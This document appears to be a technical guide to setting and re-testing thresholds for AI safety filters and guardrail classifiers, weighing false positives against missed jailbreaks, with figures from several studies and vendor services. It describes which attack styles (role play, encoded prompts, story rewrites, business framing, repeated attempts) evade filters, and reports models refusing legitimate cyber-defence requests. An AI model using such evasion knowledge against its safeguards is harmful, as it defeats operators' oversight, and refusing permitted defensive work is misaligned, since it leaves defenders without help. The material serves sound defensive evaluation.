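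The harm from a missed attack depends on what happens next. If the model refuses three missed attacks in four and those do no harm, the break-even point is four times as high, so a successful attack would have to do as much harm as about 856 false positives to outweigh the benefit of loosening. But an attacker who finds a prompt that gets through can send it again or share it. The calculation treats the 70 attacks as a fixed number, while loosening the filter may lead to more attacks of the kind it now misses. This is a good reason to keep a cap on the FNR even when the calculation favours loosening.

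### Google DeepMind's weighted error

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how Google DeepMind handled this choice for probes it built to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. Running them takes little extra compute because the model has to produce those activations anyway. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

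For each probe, the team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

weighted error = Σ (w_i × error_i) / Σ w_i

Each error_i is the FPR or FNR on one collection of prompts. Its weight is 50 for an FPR on ordinary prompts, 5 for an FNR, and 2 for an FPR on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The team wanted the probes to flag almost no ordinary prompts but was willing to accept an occasional flag on a harmless security question.

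The validation data, on which the team set the threshold, had only two collections, short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The formula there reduces to:

(50 × FPR + 5 × FNR) / 55

With no hard negatives in the validation data, the weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different from the validation data. The short ordinary prompts in the test data were all about coding, while none of those in the validation data were. The test data also included multi-turn conversations, prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, and two kinds of jailbreak. For the first kind, the team applied known jailbreak techniques to the short attacks. For the second, which the paper calls automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story that hid the request, and another model checked that the answer was still harmful.

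An appendix reports the same experiment with a weight of 1 instead of 5 on each FNR. The team started with a weight of 1 but dropped it because the FNRs were extremely high. The table gives both sets of results for the probe design the team selected for further experiments.

| Test data | FNR weight 5 | FNR weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **FPR** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
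| Short security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| **FNR** | | |
| Existing jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Automated red teaming | 42.46% | 69.61% |

With the original weights, the FNR ranged from 2.41% on existing jailbreaks to 42.46% on automated red teaming. The only attacks in the validation data were short ones, and their FNR of 8.58% gave no indication that the probe would miss a quarter of multi-turn attacks and two fifths of rewritten ones. A team that tested only with published jailbreaks would have underestimated these miss rates even more, because adding a known jailbreak to the short attacks made them easier for this probe to catch.

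Lowering the FNR weight reduced every FPR and raised every FNR. The miss rate roughly doubled for short attacks and more than tripled for existing jailbreaks and long attacks. Another probe, designed by an automated search, had a larger gap between slices. Its FNR rose from 9.74% to 23.67% on short attacks and from 11.28% to 47.28% on existing jailbreaks.

These comparisons may involve more than a change of threshold. For each design, the team trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The weights affect that error, so changing them may also have changed which version the team kept. The table still shows the results of different priorities, but part of the rise in missed attacks could come from using a different version.

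Missed attacks count for more than they appear to under a weight of 50 against 5, because the weights apply to rates and a missed attack changes its rate much more than a false positive does. Among a million requests with 1,000 attacks, one more missed attack raises the FNR by 1/1,000, while one more false positive raises the FPR by 1/999,000. With one harmless collection and one attack collection, as in the validation data, a 10-to-1 weight on the FPR makes a missed attack count as much as 999/10, or about 100, false positives. That is below the break-even figure of 214, so these weights would favour loosening the filter in the million-request example. The appendix's 50-to-1 weight makes a missed attack count as much as about 20 false positives.

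These exchange rates hold only for that base rate. If 1% of requests were attacks, the 10-to-1 weight would make a missed attack count as about 10 false positives. Operators who want to use these weights should convert them into counts for their own service before deciding whether they are reasonable.

The choice of weights can also change which filter looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had the lowest test error of any method with the original weights, but six of the probes had lower error with the appendix's weights. Gemini's own error rates were the same in both cases because it has no threshold to adjust.

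A single weighted error figure is a poor substitute for the individual rates used to calculate it. The paper reports a test error of 2.64% for the selected probe, but applying the published formula to the nine rates in the table gives about 4.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even if the two figures agreed, an operator couldn't tell from them that the probe missed 42% of the attacks in one slice.

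Kramár and colleagues also occasionally tried hard limits on the FPR, but found the results confusing because the measure changed abruptly when a probe's FPR crossed the limit. They had more success with two thresholds. The probe classified prompts that scored below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a language model classified the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large.

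### Starting loose or starting strict

An operator with little evidence about live traffic can start from the vendor's recommended settings. Google Cloud recommends starting Model Armor at "High" or "Medium and above", its two looser levels, to keep false positives down. Its example configuration sets the prompt injection and jailbreak filter to Medium, or to High for applications such as Gemini Enterprise. If false positives remain common, the operator moves to High. If protection in one category seems too weak, the operator can cautiously tighten that category alone after thorough testing.

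This approach spares users from needless blocks, and the example configuration tests for that by running known safe queries and measuring the FPR on typical traffic. Neither test can reveal a missed attack. Google Cloud gives better general advice on this point, which is to use a representative set of prompts and responses with known good and bad examples. An operator who follows only the example configuration could move from Medium to High and see false positives fall without measuring what the change let through.

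Other operators start strict and loosen the filter as they gather evidence, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5. Google Cloud also says that "Low and above", its strictest level, may suit prompt injection and jailbreak detection where preventing missed attacks is critical, but it advises caution because of false positives.

The main reason to start with a strict threshold is that its mistakes are easier to find. Blocked users complain, and their prompts show the operator which harmless requests the filter blocks. Missed attacks produce no such reports, so an operator who starts with a loose threshold may wait a long time for evidence that it is too loose. A loose start is reasonable if a missed attack would do little harm, or if the operator already has a good attack set and has measured the FNR.

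A strict start has costs of its own, and they can fall on people doing important work. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this competition, students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, but models refused 12.2% of them outright. Refusal rates depended heavily on the task:

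| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. When the researchers removed such statements from refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

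The refusals Scale measured came from the models themselves, not from a separate filter, so loosening a guardrail would not have helped these students. The study is still relevant to the harm false positives do, because a filter that reacts to the same vocabulary could block the same people, and an average FPR would not show this. Campbell's results are also a reason to question the low weight the Gemini work gives security questions. Blocking 6.71% of those questions may be acceptable for a general chatbot. In a product that security teams rely on during an attack, each of those blocks could do more harm than a blocked request for a recipe, and the weights should reflect that.

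Operators can also limit both missed attacks and false alarms from the start by setting different confidence levels for different uses. Google Cloud recommends separate settings for prompts and responses, and different levels for different categories of harm. A company could then filter more strictly for prompt injection than for harassment, for example.

### What to write down before the change

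Whatever rule the operator uses, they should write down the maximum acceptable rise in the FNR before anyone sees results for the new threshold. Once the results are in, the fall in false positives will be obvious and popular, and people will be tempted to accept whatever happened to the FNR. Freezing the threshold before the final test, as Dingeto and Leeney do, guards against a similar temptation.

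The limit should have an overall figure and one for each slice, such as an attack family, a language, long prompts or conversations of several turns. With only an overall limit, an operator could accept a change like the one that made Ahmed and colleagues' filter miss every DrAttack prompt. The limits needn't be equal. An operator might accept a larger rise in missed attacks that produce rude jokes than in missed attacks that could expose customer records.

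Each limit is clearer when given as both a rise in percentage points and a multiple of the current FNR. In the Gemini results, lowering the FNR weight more than tripled the number of missed attacks on existing jailbreaks, but a limit in points alone could allow this because the FNR rose by only 5.3 points. On automated red teaming, the FNR rose by 27 points, which a limit on the multiple alone could allow because misses increased by only 64%.

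For the million-request example, the record might look like this:

| Item | Written before the change |
|---|---|
| Current and proposed thresholds | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Current overall FNR | 5% |
| Highest acceptable overall FNR | 7%, a rise of 2 points |
| Extra missed attacks at that limit | 20 per million requests |
| Highest acceptable rise in any slice | 3 points, and no more than double |
| Assumed base rate | 1 in 1,000 |
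| Assumed cost of a missed attack | 100 false positives |

This change would pass the cost rule, since 100 is less than 214, but it would violate the limits because the overall FNR would be 12%. Writing down both the rule and the limits means the operator has to decide in advance which takes priority. In this record the limits do, because the cost is a rough guess and attackers may exploit whatever the filter starts to miss.

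A limit for a slice is useful only if the slice has enough attacks to test it. Showing with 95% confidence that the FNR is below 10% takes at least 29 attacks if none are missed, and considerably more if any are. If a slice is too small, the operator should collect more attacks or record that the limit is untested. If the FNR at the new threshold exceeds any limit, the operator keeps the old threshold or tries a smaller step.

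## Re-testing on known attacks before and after the change

Limits on missed attacks are useful only if the operator can measure the misses. The simplest way is to run attacks that people have already labelled through the filter and compare its decisions at the old and new thresholds. Loosening the threshold doesn't change the scores the filter assigns, so a single run usually covers both thresholds.

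### The procedure

1. Fix the version of the filter and of any software that prepares text for it.
2. Assemble a labelled set of attacks and harmless texts. Give each text an ID and tag it with its slices.
3. Run the whole set through the filter and store each raw score, along with the filter version and any error.
4. Apply both thresholds to the stored scores.
5. List every attack that the filter blocks at the old threshold and lets through at the new one.
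6. Read those attacks.
7. For each slice, compare the rise in the FNR with the limit set in advance.

For a move from 0.5 to 0.7, four invented entries might look like this:

| ID | Label | Slice | Score | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-014 | Attack | Role play | 0.93 | Blocked | Blocked | None |
| A-201 | Attack | Base64 | 0.64 | Blocked | Let through | New miss |
| A-377 | Attack | Role play | 0.31 | Let through | Let through | None, already missed |
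| H-052 | Harmless | Security question | 0.58 | Blocked | Let through | False positive removed |

With a hosted filter, it is easy to forget to keep the version the same across both tests, because the vendor can replace the model behind it. A Model Armor template (a saved set of filter settings) can name a version such as v3 or use an alias such as Stable. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, templates with an alias move to new versions automatically. *Model Armor release notes* records that v3 became the Stable version in all but two regions on 18 September 2026, and *Model Armor filter version history* reports that v3 has far fewer false positives and better detection. An operator who loosened a template's threshold that week could easily have attributed an improvement to the new threshold when it came from the new version.

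Naming a version number mostly prevents this, but a named version can still change. The version history lists an upgrade to v3's content filters on 20 July, two months after the first v3 release and before v3 became Stable. Templates that name a retired version fall back to the Stable one, and v1 and v2 will be retired on 17 December 2026. Each response includes the version that produced it, so the operator can store the version with the score and reject a run that mixes two versions.

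OpenAI's *Moderation* warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, so rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Scores saved six months ago are therefore a poor baseline, and rescoring the whole set of known attacks when the threshold changes is safer.

The test set needs harmless texts as well as attacks, because on attacks alone, loosening the threshold can never look better than leaving it where it is. Red Hat, in a walkthrough of the open-source evaluation platform EvalHub, notes that a guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect result on a set of only attacks. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide to an open-source testing tool, recommends including borderline prompts because they reveal false positives and show how sensitive the results are to the threshold. One of its examples is a request to explain SQL injection,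 a common attack on databases, for educational purposes.

Reading the new misses can reveal a technique that many of them share, and how much harm each could do. It can also expose wrong labels. Red Hat's example of a jailbreak from a public dataset is a placeholder for a prompt followed by an instruction to end with "Shakespeare", which is hard to recognise as an attack on its own. But correcting labels only among the new misses will make the change look safer than it is, because every correction removes a miss. The same reviewer should also check a sample of the texts labelled harmless that the guardrail no longer flags, because some may be attacks.

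### When the service returns only levels or verdicts

Some services return a confidence level instead of a numerical score. One run is still enough if the service reports the level for every text, including texts it wouldn't block.

Lakera's *Guard Results API Endpoint* describes an API call designed for this kind of test. The call rates each text from L1 (confident that the threat is present) to L5 (threat unlikely) without deciding whether to block it. Lakera doesn't log these calls as screening requests, so testing a thousand attacks won't trigger alerts. Operators can set the sensitivity from L1 (the most lenient) to L4 (the strictest and the default). If these settings correspond to the ratings, moving from L4 to L3 lets through the texts rated L4, and the operator can list the attacks among them without a second run.

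AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* documents that a content filter's result on Amazon Bedrock includes its confidence level. By default, though, the response covers only content that breaches the current settings, so a run at a loose strength would omit the attacks the operator is looking for. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes an option that returns the other results too. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which operators can try different strengths without blocking anyone.

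Bedrock has another call that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each check and leaves the decision to the application, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. This call gives finer results, but an operator should re-test with the call that the live application uses, since the two calls may give different results for the same text.

When Model Armor screens prompts for Gemini automatically, the response shows that it blocked a prompt but not the result of each filter. Promptfoo recommends calling Model Armor's own API to get those results, which also avoids paying for Gemini to answer every test prompt. The operator should first try a few texts to confirm that the confidence level in the response describes the text and doesn't just repeat the template's setting.

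| Service and call | What it returns | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Score from 0 to 1 per category | One |
| Bedrock, separate checks | Score from 0 to 1 per check | One |
| Bedrock content filters, full output | None, low, medium or high | One |
| Lakera results endpoint | L1 to L5 | One |
| Model Armor, direct call | Confidence of each match | One at the tightest level, if the response gives the text's own level |
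| Model Armor through Gemini | Blocked or not | One per setting |

If the service returns only verdicts, the operator has to run the set once at each setting and match the results by ID. Promptfoo can do this by sending every prompt to two copies of the same model, one behind a strict Model Armor template and one behind a moderate template. It then shows the results side by side. The test files for OpenAI's guardrail evaluation tool require a unique ID for each case.

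If the operator tests the old and new settings in separate runs, they should run the old setting again after the new one. If the two runs at the old setting disagree, something other than the threshold is affecting the results. Verdicts don't show which attacks the filter only just catches at the new setting, so the operator can't tell from them which attacks an even looser threshold would miss.

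### Estimating how much the misses rose

Suppose the attack set has 1,000 attacks and gives the same rates as the million-request example. The operator can sort them into four groups:

| | Caught at new threshold | Missed at new threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caught at old threshold** | 880 | 70 | 950 |
| **Missed at old threshold** | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a paired comparison, because each attack has a result at both thresholds. The attacks whose result changed are the discordant pairs. A common test for such data is McNemar's, which asks whether changes in the two directions are equally likely. If *b* attacks are newly missed and *c* are newly caught, its statistic is:

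(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

With fixed scores, loosening always leaves *c* at zero, so the test checks a possibility that the operator already knows to be false. It can also mislead, because five new misses give an exact p-value of 0.06, which is usually called "not significant", even though the filter used to block all five attacks. Six new misses give 0.03. The operator needs to estimate how often other attacks of the same kind will go from blocked to missed.

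The rise in the FNR here is 70 / 1,000, or 7 percentage points. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rise. For an observed share *r* among *n* attacks, it is:

(*r* + z²/2*n* ± z × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) / (1 + z²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With *r* = 0.07 and *n* = 1,000, the interval runs from about 5.6% to 8.8%. The limit in the example record was a rise of 2 points, so the change fails even at the low end of the interval, and more testing is very unlikely to change that result.

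If the operator treated the two FNRs as coming from separate groups of attacks, the interval would run from about 4.6 to 9.4 points. It would be about 50% wider than the paired interval because it would allow for differences between the groups, even though both FNRs come from the same attacks.

#### When there are no new misses

A re-test with no new misses doesn't prove that the change is free. If the true rise is *q*, the chance that *n* independent attacks show no new misses is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

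upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

The approximation is known as the rule of three.

| Attacks tested, no new misses | Rise could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 points |
| 50 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points |
| 300 | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points |

Under this rule, the operator needs 149 attacks to show that the overall rise is no more than 2 points, if none are newly missed. With 1,000 attacks, up to 12 can be newly missed. For the 3-point limit on each slice, 99 attacks are enough if none are newly missed, but one new miss among 100 puts the upper bound at 4.7 points.

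Few operators have 100 attacks for every slice, so most should focus on the slices where a missed attack would do the most harm. Checking more slices also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If 20 slices each have a true rise right at the limit, about one will pass at the 95% level.

#### Comparing two filters

McNemar's test is more useful for comparing two different filters, since each may catch attacks that the other misses. Red Hat ran the same prompt-injection benchmark on a guardrail that looks for fixed text patterns and on a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The pattern matcher blocked 16.5% of attacks and 3.3% of harmless prompts, while the classifier blocked 82.3% of attacks and 2.3% of harmless prompts.

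These totals don't show how much the pattern matcher would add if an operator used both filters, as Red Hat suggests. The classifier missed 17.7% of attacks, which could include every attack that the pattern matcher caught, or none of them. The operator needs the result for each attack to measure this overlap. An operator can also use EvalHub to compare two thresholds by running the benchmark on two configurations of the same filter and keeping the results for each prompt.

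### Unit 42's comparison of three platforms

Unit 42's study of three cloud platforms illustrates how much a few hundred or a thousand prompts can establish. Unit 42 ran 123 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and 1,000 harmless prompts through the platforms' input filters. The harmless prompts included general knowledge questions, mathematics, code reviews, image requests and innocent uses of words such as "kill". The 95% Wilson intervals in the table are calculated from Unit 42's counts.

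| | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | 95% interval | Attacks missed (of 123) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 | 0.02–0.6% | 51 | 33–50% |
| Platform 2 | 6 | 0.3–1.3% | 11 | 5–15% |
| Platform 3 | 131 | 11–15% | 9 | 4–13% |

Platform 1 clearly missed more of these attacks than the other platforms, and Platform 3 clearly blocked more of the harmless prompts. Unit 42's figures don't account for seven attacks on Platform 1, but counting them as misses would only make that platform's result worse.

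Platform 3 caught two more of the 123 attacks than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more harmless prompts. The two-attack difference is too small to show which platform misses fewer attacks. Unit 42 publishes totals rather than the result for each prompt, but its examples and its breakdown by technique imply that between one and eight attacks got past both platforms. McNemar's test finds no reliable difference for any overlap in that range.

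The study also doesn't show that Platform 1 has a lower FPR than Platform 2. Platform 1 blocked only one harmless prompt, which Platform 2 allowed, while Platform 2 blocked six that Platform 1 allowed. McNemar's exact test on these seven prompts gives a p-value of 0.125.

Platform 3's FPR of 13.1% also depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Mathematics questions made up 95 of its 131 false positives, so the rate might be much lower for a service whose users rarely ask about mathematics and much higher for a homework helper. Role play was the most common technique among the missed attacks on every platform, accounting for 42 of 51, 10 of 11 and 7 of 9 misses. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of role-play prompts in the full set, so it's unclear whether role play got through more often than other techniques.

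All three platforms were tested at their strictest settings, which gives one point on each ROC curve and doesn't show how many more attacks they would miss at looser settings. An operator could measure this by running the same 1,123 prompts at the next looser setting and recording the result for each one.

### Making the comparison routine

Operators who often change their filters can automate the re-test. Daystrom is a tool for custom topic filters on Prisma AIRS, a screening service from Palo Alto Networks. It has a language model repeatedly rewrite the description of a forbidden topic and tests each new version. According to cdot65's *Metrics & Evaluation*, the test set from the second round onwards combines texts that the previous version got wrong, texts that it got right, and newly written texts.

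Daystrom's "regression tier" is the set of texts that the previous version got right, and a regression is any of them that the new version gets wrong. With fixed scores, loosening a threshold can cause regressions only among attacks, so the number of regressions equals the number of new misses. In the example, the tier would include the 950 attacks that the filter caught at the old threshold, and the filter would miss 70 of them at the new one. Those 70 are 7.4% of the attacks in the tier but raise the FNR by 7.0 percentage points, so the operator should check which figure a tool reports before comparing it with a limit.

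The tool's main target is coverage, the lower of recall and the share of harmless texts that the filter lets through. In the million-request example, coverage falls from 95% to 88% because it equals recall both before and after the change, so the improvement in FPR doesn't affect it. Coverage can also rise when the filter misses more attacks. If recall fell from 99% to 92% while the share of harmless texts let through rose from 85% to 92%, coverage would rise by seven points even though missed attacks would increase eightfold, which the number of regressions would show.

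Daystrom generates more new tests for the categories where the previous version made the most mistakes. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the test set harder in a different way each round, so a change in coverage may come from the tests rather than the guardrail. A later tool, described in cdot65's *Metrics & Evaluation*, uses a fixed file of prompts and returns every misclassified text. cdot65's *Guardrail Optimization* describes the full cycle, in which an AI agent makes a change, tests it on that file, and then keeps or reverts the change. A fixed file is better for judging a threshold change, and the operator can add newly discovered attacks between changes.

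### How a re-test can mislead

Many attack sets contain dozens of versions of the same template, each with a different harmful request inserted. Their scores tend to move together, as they did for the DrAttack prompts in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated attacks. A common correction divides the number of attacks by the design effect:

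design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of versions per template, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same template (1 means they always agree). Suppose the 1,000 attacks consist of 20 templates with 50 versions each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 25.5, so the set provides about as much evidence as 39 unrelated attacks. The interval for the 70 new misses widens from 5.6–8.8% to about 2–19%. Adding templates would narrow it much faster than adding versions. The operator should also report new misses by template, since 50 misses from one template would require a different response than 50 from 20 templates.

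An attack set can also be too easy. Operators may build one from prompts that their filter has already blocked, because those are the attacks they know about. Such a set contains nothing that the old filter missed and may contain few attacks that it only just caught. If every attack scores above 0.95, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 will produce no new misses, however many attacks the set has. The rule of three will still give a reassuring upper bound on the rate of new misses, but the bound applies only to attacks as obvious as these. If a plot of the scores shows hardly any attacks in or near the band between the two thresholds, the operator needs more varied attacks before drawing a conclusion, though even a varied set can't cover attacks that nobody has collected.

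Filters that give different verdicts on different runs need more than one run. The reasoning guardrail that Na tested gave opposite verdicts for 2.5% of texts. If attacks changed at the same rate, two runs of 1,000 attacks at the same threshold would disagree on about 25, and about half of these would look like new misses. Suppose separate runs at the old and new settings show 83 newly missed attacks and 13 newly caught. The net rise is still 7 points, but the interval is now about 5.1 to 8.9 points:

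(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

McNemar's test makes sense here because an attack can change from caught to missed or from missed to caught. Applying both thresholds to one set of stored scores would remove the noise from the comparison, but it would also hide the effect of repeated attempts. If an attack gets through on one attempt in four, and the attempts are independent, four attempts give an attacker a 68% chance of success. It is therefore worth running each attack several times and recording how often it gets through.

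Choosing the threshold on the test set makes the result look better than it should. Suppose the old filter catches all 100 attacks in a set, and the operator raises the threshold to the lowest score among them. The re-test will show no new misses, even though another attack of the same kind would have about a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold. For a single threshold this bias is small, and the 3-point upper bound from the rule of three allows for it. But if the operator split the same attacks into ten slices of ten and set a threshold for each this way, a new attack would have about a 9% chance of scoring below its threshold, and the re-test would still show no new misses. Choosing thresholds on one half of the attacks and testing them on the other avoids this bias, provided all versions of a template are in the same half.

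Sometimes the re-test shows no change because another safeguard still blocks the text. For topics such as explosives, cdot65 found that built-in protections in Prisma AIRS blocked every prompt, even unrelated ones, regardless of the custom filter's description. Google's platform for running Gemini can apply its own safety filters alongside a project's Model Armor settings, in which case the most restrictive result applies, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. A text that the looser setting allows could therefore stay blocked. The operator should check which filter blocked each text before concluding that the change lets no more attacks through.

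According to the same guide, the platform skips Model Armor and continues with the request when Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Promptfoo warns that an ordinary answer with no sign of a block therefore doesn't prove that any screening took place. It treats partial, failed and skipped checks as indeterminate rather than clean.

A check skipped at the new setting looks like a new miss, while one skipped at the old setting can hide a new miss because the filter appears to have missed that attack all along. If 5% of checks were skipped during the old run of 1,000 attacks, three or four of the 70 new misses would be hidden. About 44 other attacks would appear to be newly caught, which should prompt the operator to check the logs before trusting the result.

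Other errors can make a filter look worse than it is. When Model Armor blocks a response, Promptfoo's Gemini integration currently treats the block as a general provider error, so its ordinary guardrail test doesn't count it as a catch. OpenAI's moderation results can also contain an error in place of scores, and a script that read a missing score as zero would record the text as harmless. EvalHub counts errors separately, and Red Hat's two runs had one error each. Operators should retry failed checks and report any that fail again separately from catches and misses.

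## Re-testing with new attacks

A fixed attack set usually understates how many attacks a looser filter will miss. The filter's developers may have trained it on the same public prompts or similar ones, so most of the set will probably still score above the new threshold. The set also stays the same while attackers adjust to whatever now gets through.

When Kramár and colleagues put less weight on missed attacks, the false negative rate of their Gemini probe rose about five times as much on rewritten attacks as on existing jailbreaks.

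New attacks don't always show a larger rise, though. If a filter already misses 90% of a class of attacks at the old threshold, loosening can add at most 10 points. A high FNR on new attacks is therefore not evidence that the change did harm, so the operator has to score them at both thresholds.

### Public prompts and novel ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations supplied 1,300 of the prompts. Young created the other 145 for the study, mostly requests set in a plausible business or research context. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%.

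Accuracy here is the share of all prompts that a model classified correctly, which makes some of the gaps misleading. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the novel ones, so a filter that blocks almost nothing does much better on the public set. The last two columns of the table show the share of attacks that each model failed to block in each set, estimated from each model's accuracy on all the attacks together, which Young also gives. The estimates are ranges because the results for the 10 harmless novel prompts are unknown.

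| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Gap (points) | Public attacks not blocked | Novel attacks not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 15–16% | 56–63% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 51–52% | 74–81% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 51–53% | 70–78% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 17–18% | 50–57% |
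| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 67–68% | 68–76% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 78–79% | 73–81% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 41–42% | 45–53% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 47–54% |

The accuracy of the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 differs by 26 points between the public and novel sets, almost entirely because of the harmless prompts. It missed about the same share of attacks in both sets. The three models that did best on public attacks missed a larger share of the novel ones. Qwen3Guard missed about one in ten public attacks and about two in three novel ones. An operator who chose a filter by its results on public prompts, and then tested a looser threshold on the same prompts, could be wrong about both the filter and the threshold.

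Young suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training, but can't prove it. The novel prompts are also inherently harder to catch. Across all ten models, the FNR was 87.3% for attacks with a business framing and 73.8% for those with a research framing. It was about 45% for jailbreaks collected online and 8–24% for the JailbreakBench categories, whose requests are openly harmful.

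Some of the novel prompts also may not count as attacks. Young's examples of boundary cases include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and most operators would want a filter to allow it. The study used only 145 novel prompts, all in English and designed with particular weaknesses in mind, so it is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how large they are on live traffic.

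Two of the models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its replies and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young's software counts a reply with no readable verdict as an error, which is apparently why Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B failed to block half of all attacks even though it explicitly allowed only 12.5%. Whether the attacks it neither blocked nor explicitly allowed get through depends on what the application does when it can't read a verdict, so an operator should run new attacks through the whole application as well as the classifier.

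### Differences between classes of attack

New attacks are most useful when they cover classes that the old set lacks. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, with unsafe prompts that used ten attack strategies. The models also classified responses and reasoning traces, which are the steps some models write out before answering. PolyGuard-8B had low error rates on prompts, with a false negative rate (FNR) of 9.58% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 9.11%. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on responses, with an FNR of 10.60% and an FPR of 14.76%. On reasoning traces, its FNR was 13.65% and its FPR was 15.77%.

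For individual attack strategies, Wu and colleagues report F1 instead of the two error rates. Encoded prompts caused the largest drop:

| Model | F1, all prompts | F1, encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 43.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0% |
| Octopus-14B | 82.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.1% | 55.0% |

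An F1 of zero means the model caught none of the attacks, so its FNR is 100%. The other drops are harder to interpret because F1 depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe. Two sizes of ShieldGemma have the same F1 on the encoded prompts, 47.3%, as they would if both flagged every prompt. If they did, only about 31% of the encoded prompts are labeled unsafe, compared with 57% of the whole set, and F1 would be lower on the encoded prompts even with the same error rates.

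Octopus's developers trained it on S-Eval, the public collection that supplied the unsafe prompts in TRACE, so its overall F1 may overstate how well it detects unfamiliar attacks. The training still didn't help it with this class.

The same filter can also look strict in one study and permissive in another. ShieldGemma-9B allowed 96% of harmless prompts in Young's test and missed two thirds of the attacks, but on TRACE its FPR was much higher than its FNR. The two studies used different prompts, and possibly different instructions to the model. Young found that ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when only the instruction template changed. A re-test should therefore use the same template as the live service, because a different template could change the results more than the new threshold does.

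### What repeated attempts do

An FNR describes a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt gets past the filter with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the million-request example, loosening the filter raises the FNR from 5% to 12%. For repeated attempts, this gives:

| Attempts | At least one miss, FNR 5% | At least one miss, FNR 12% |
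|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% |
| 10 | 40% | 72% |
| 20 | 64% | 92% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.8% |

The chance of at least one miss rises by 7 percentage points for one attempt and by 32 points for ten. After 50 attempts the difference is small again, because an attacker that persistent would probably have got past the old threshold too. The looser threshold mainly saves a persistent attacker time, since the first miss comes after about 8 attempts on average instead of 20.

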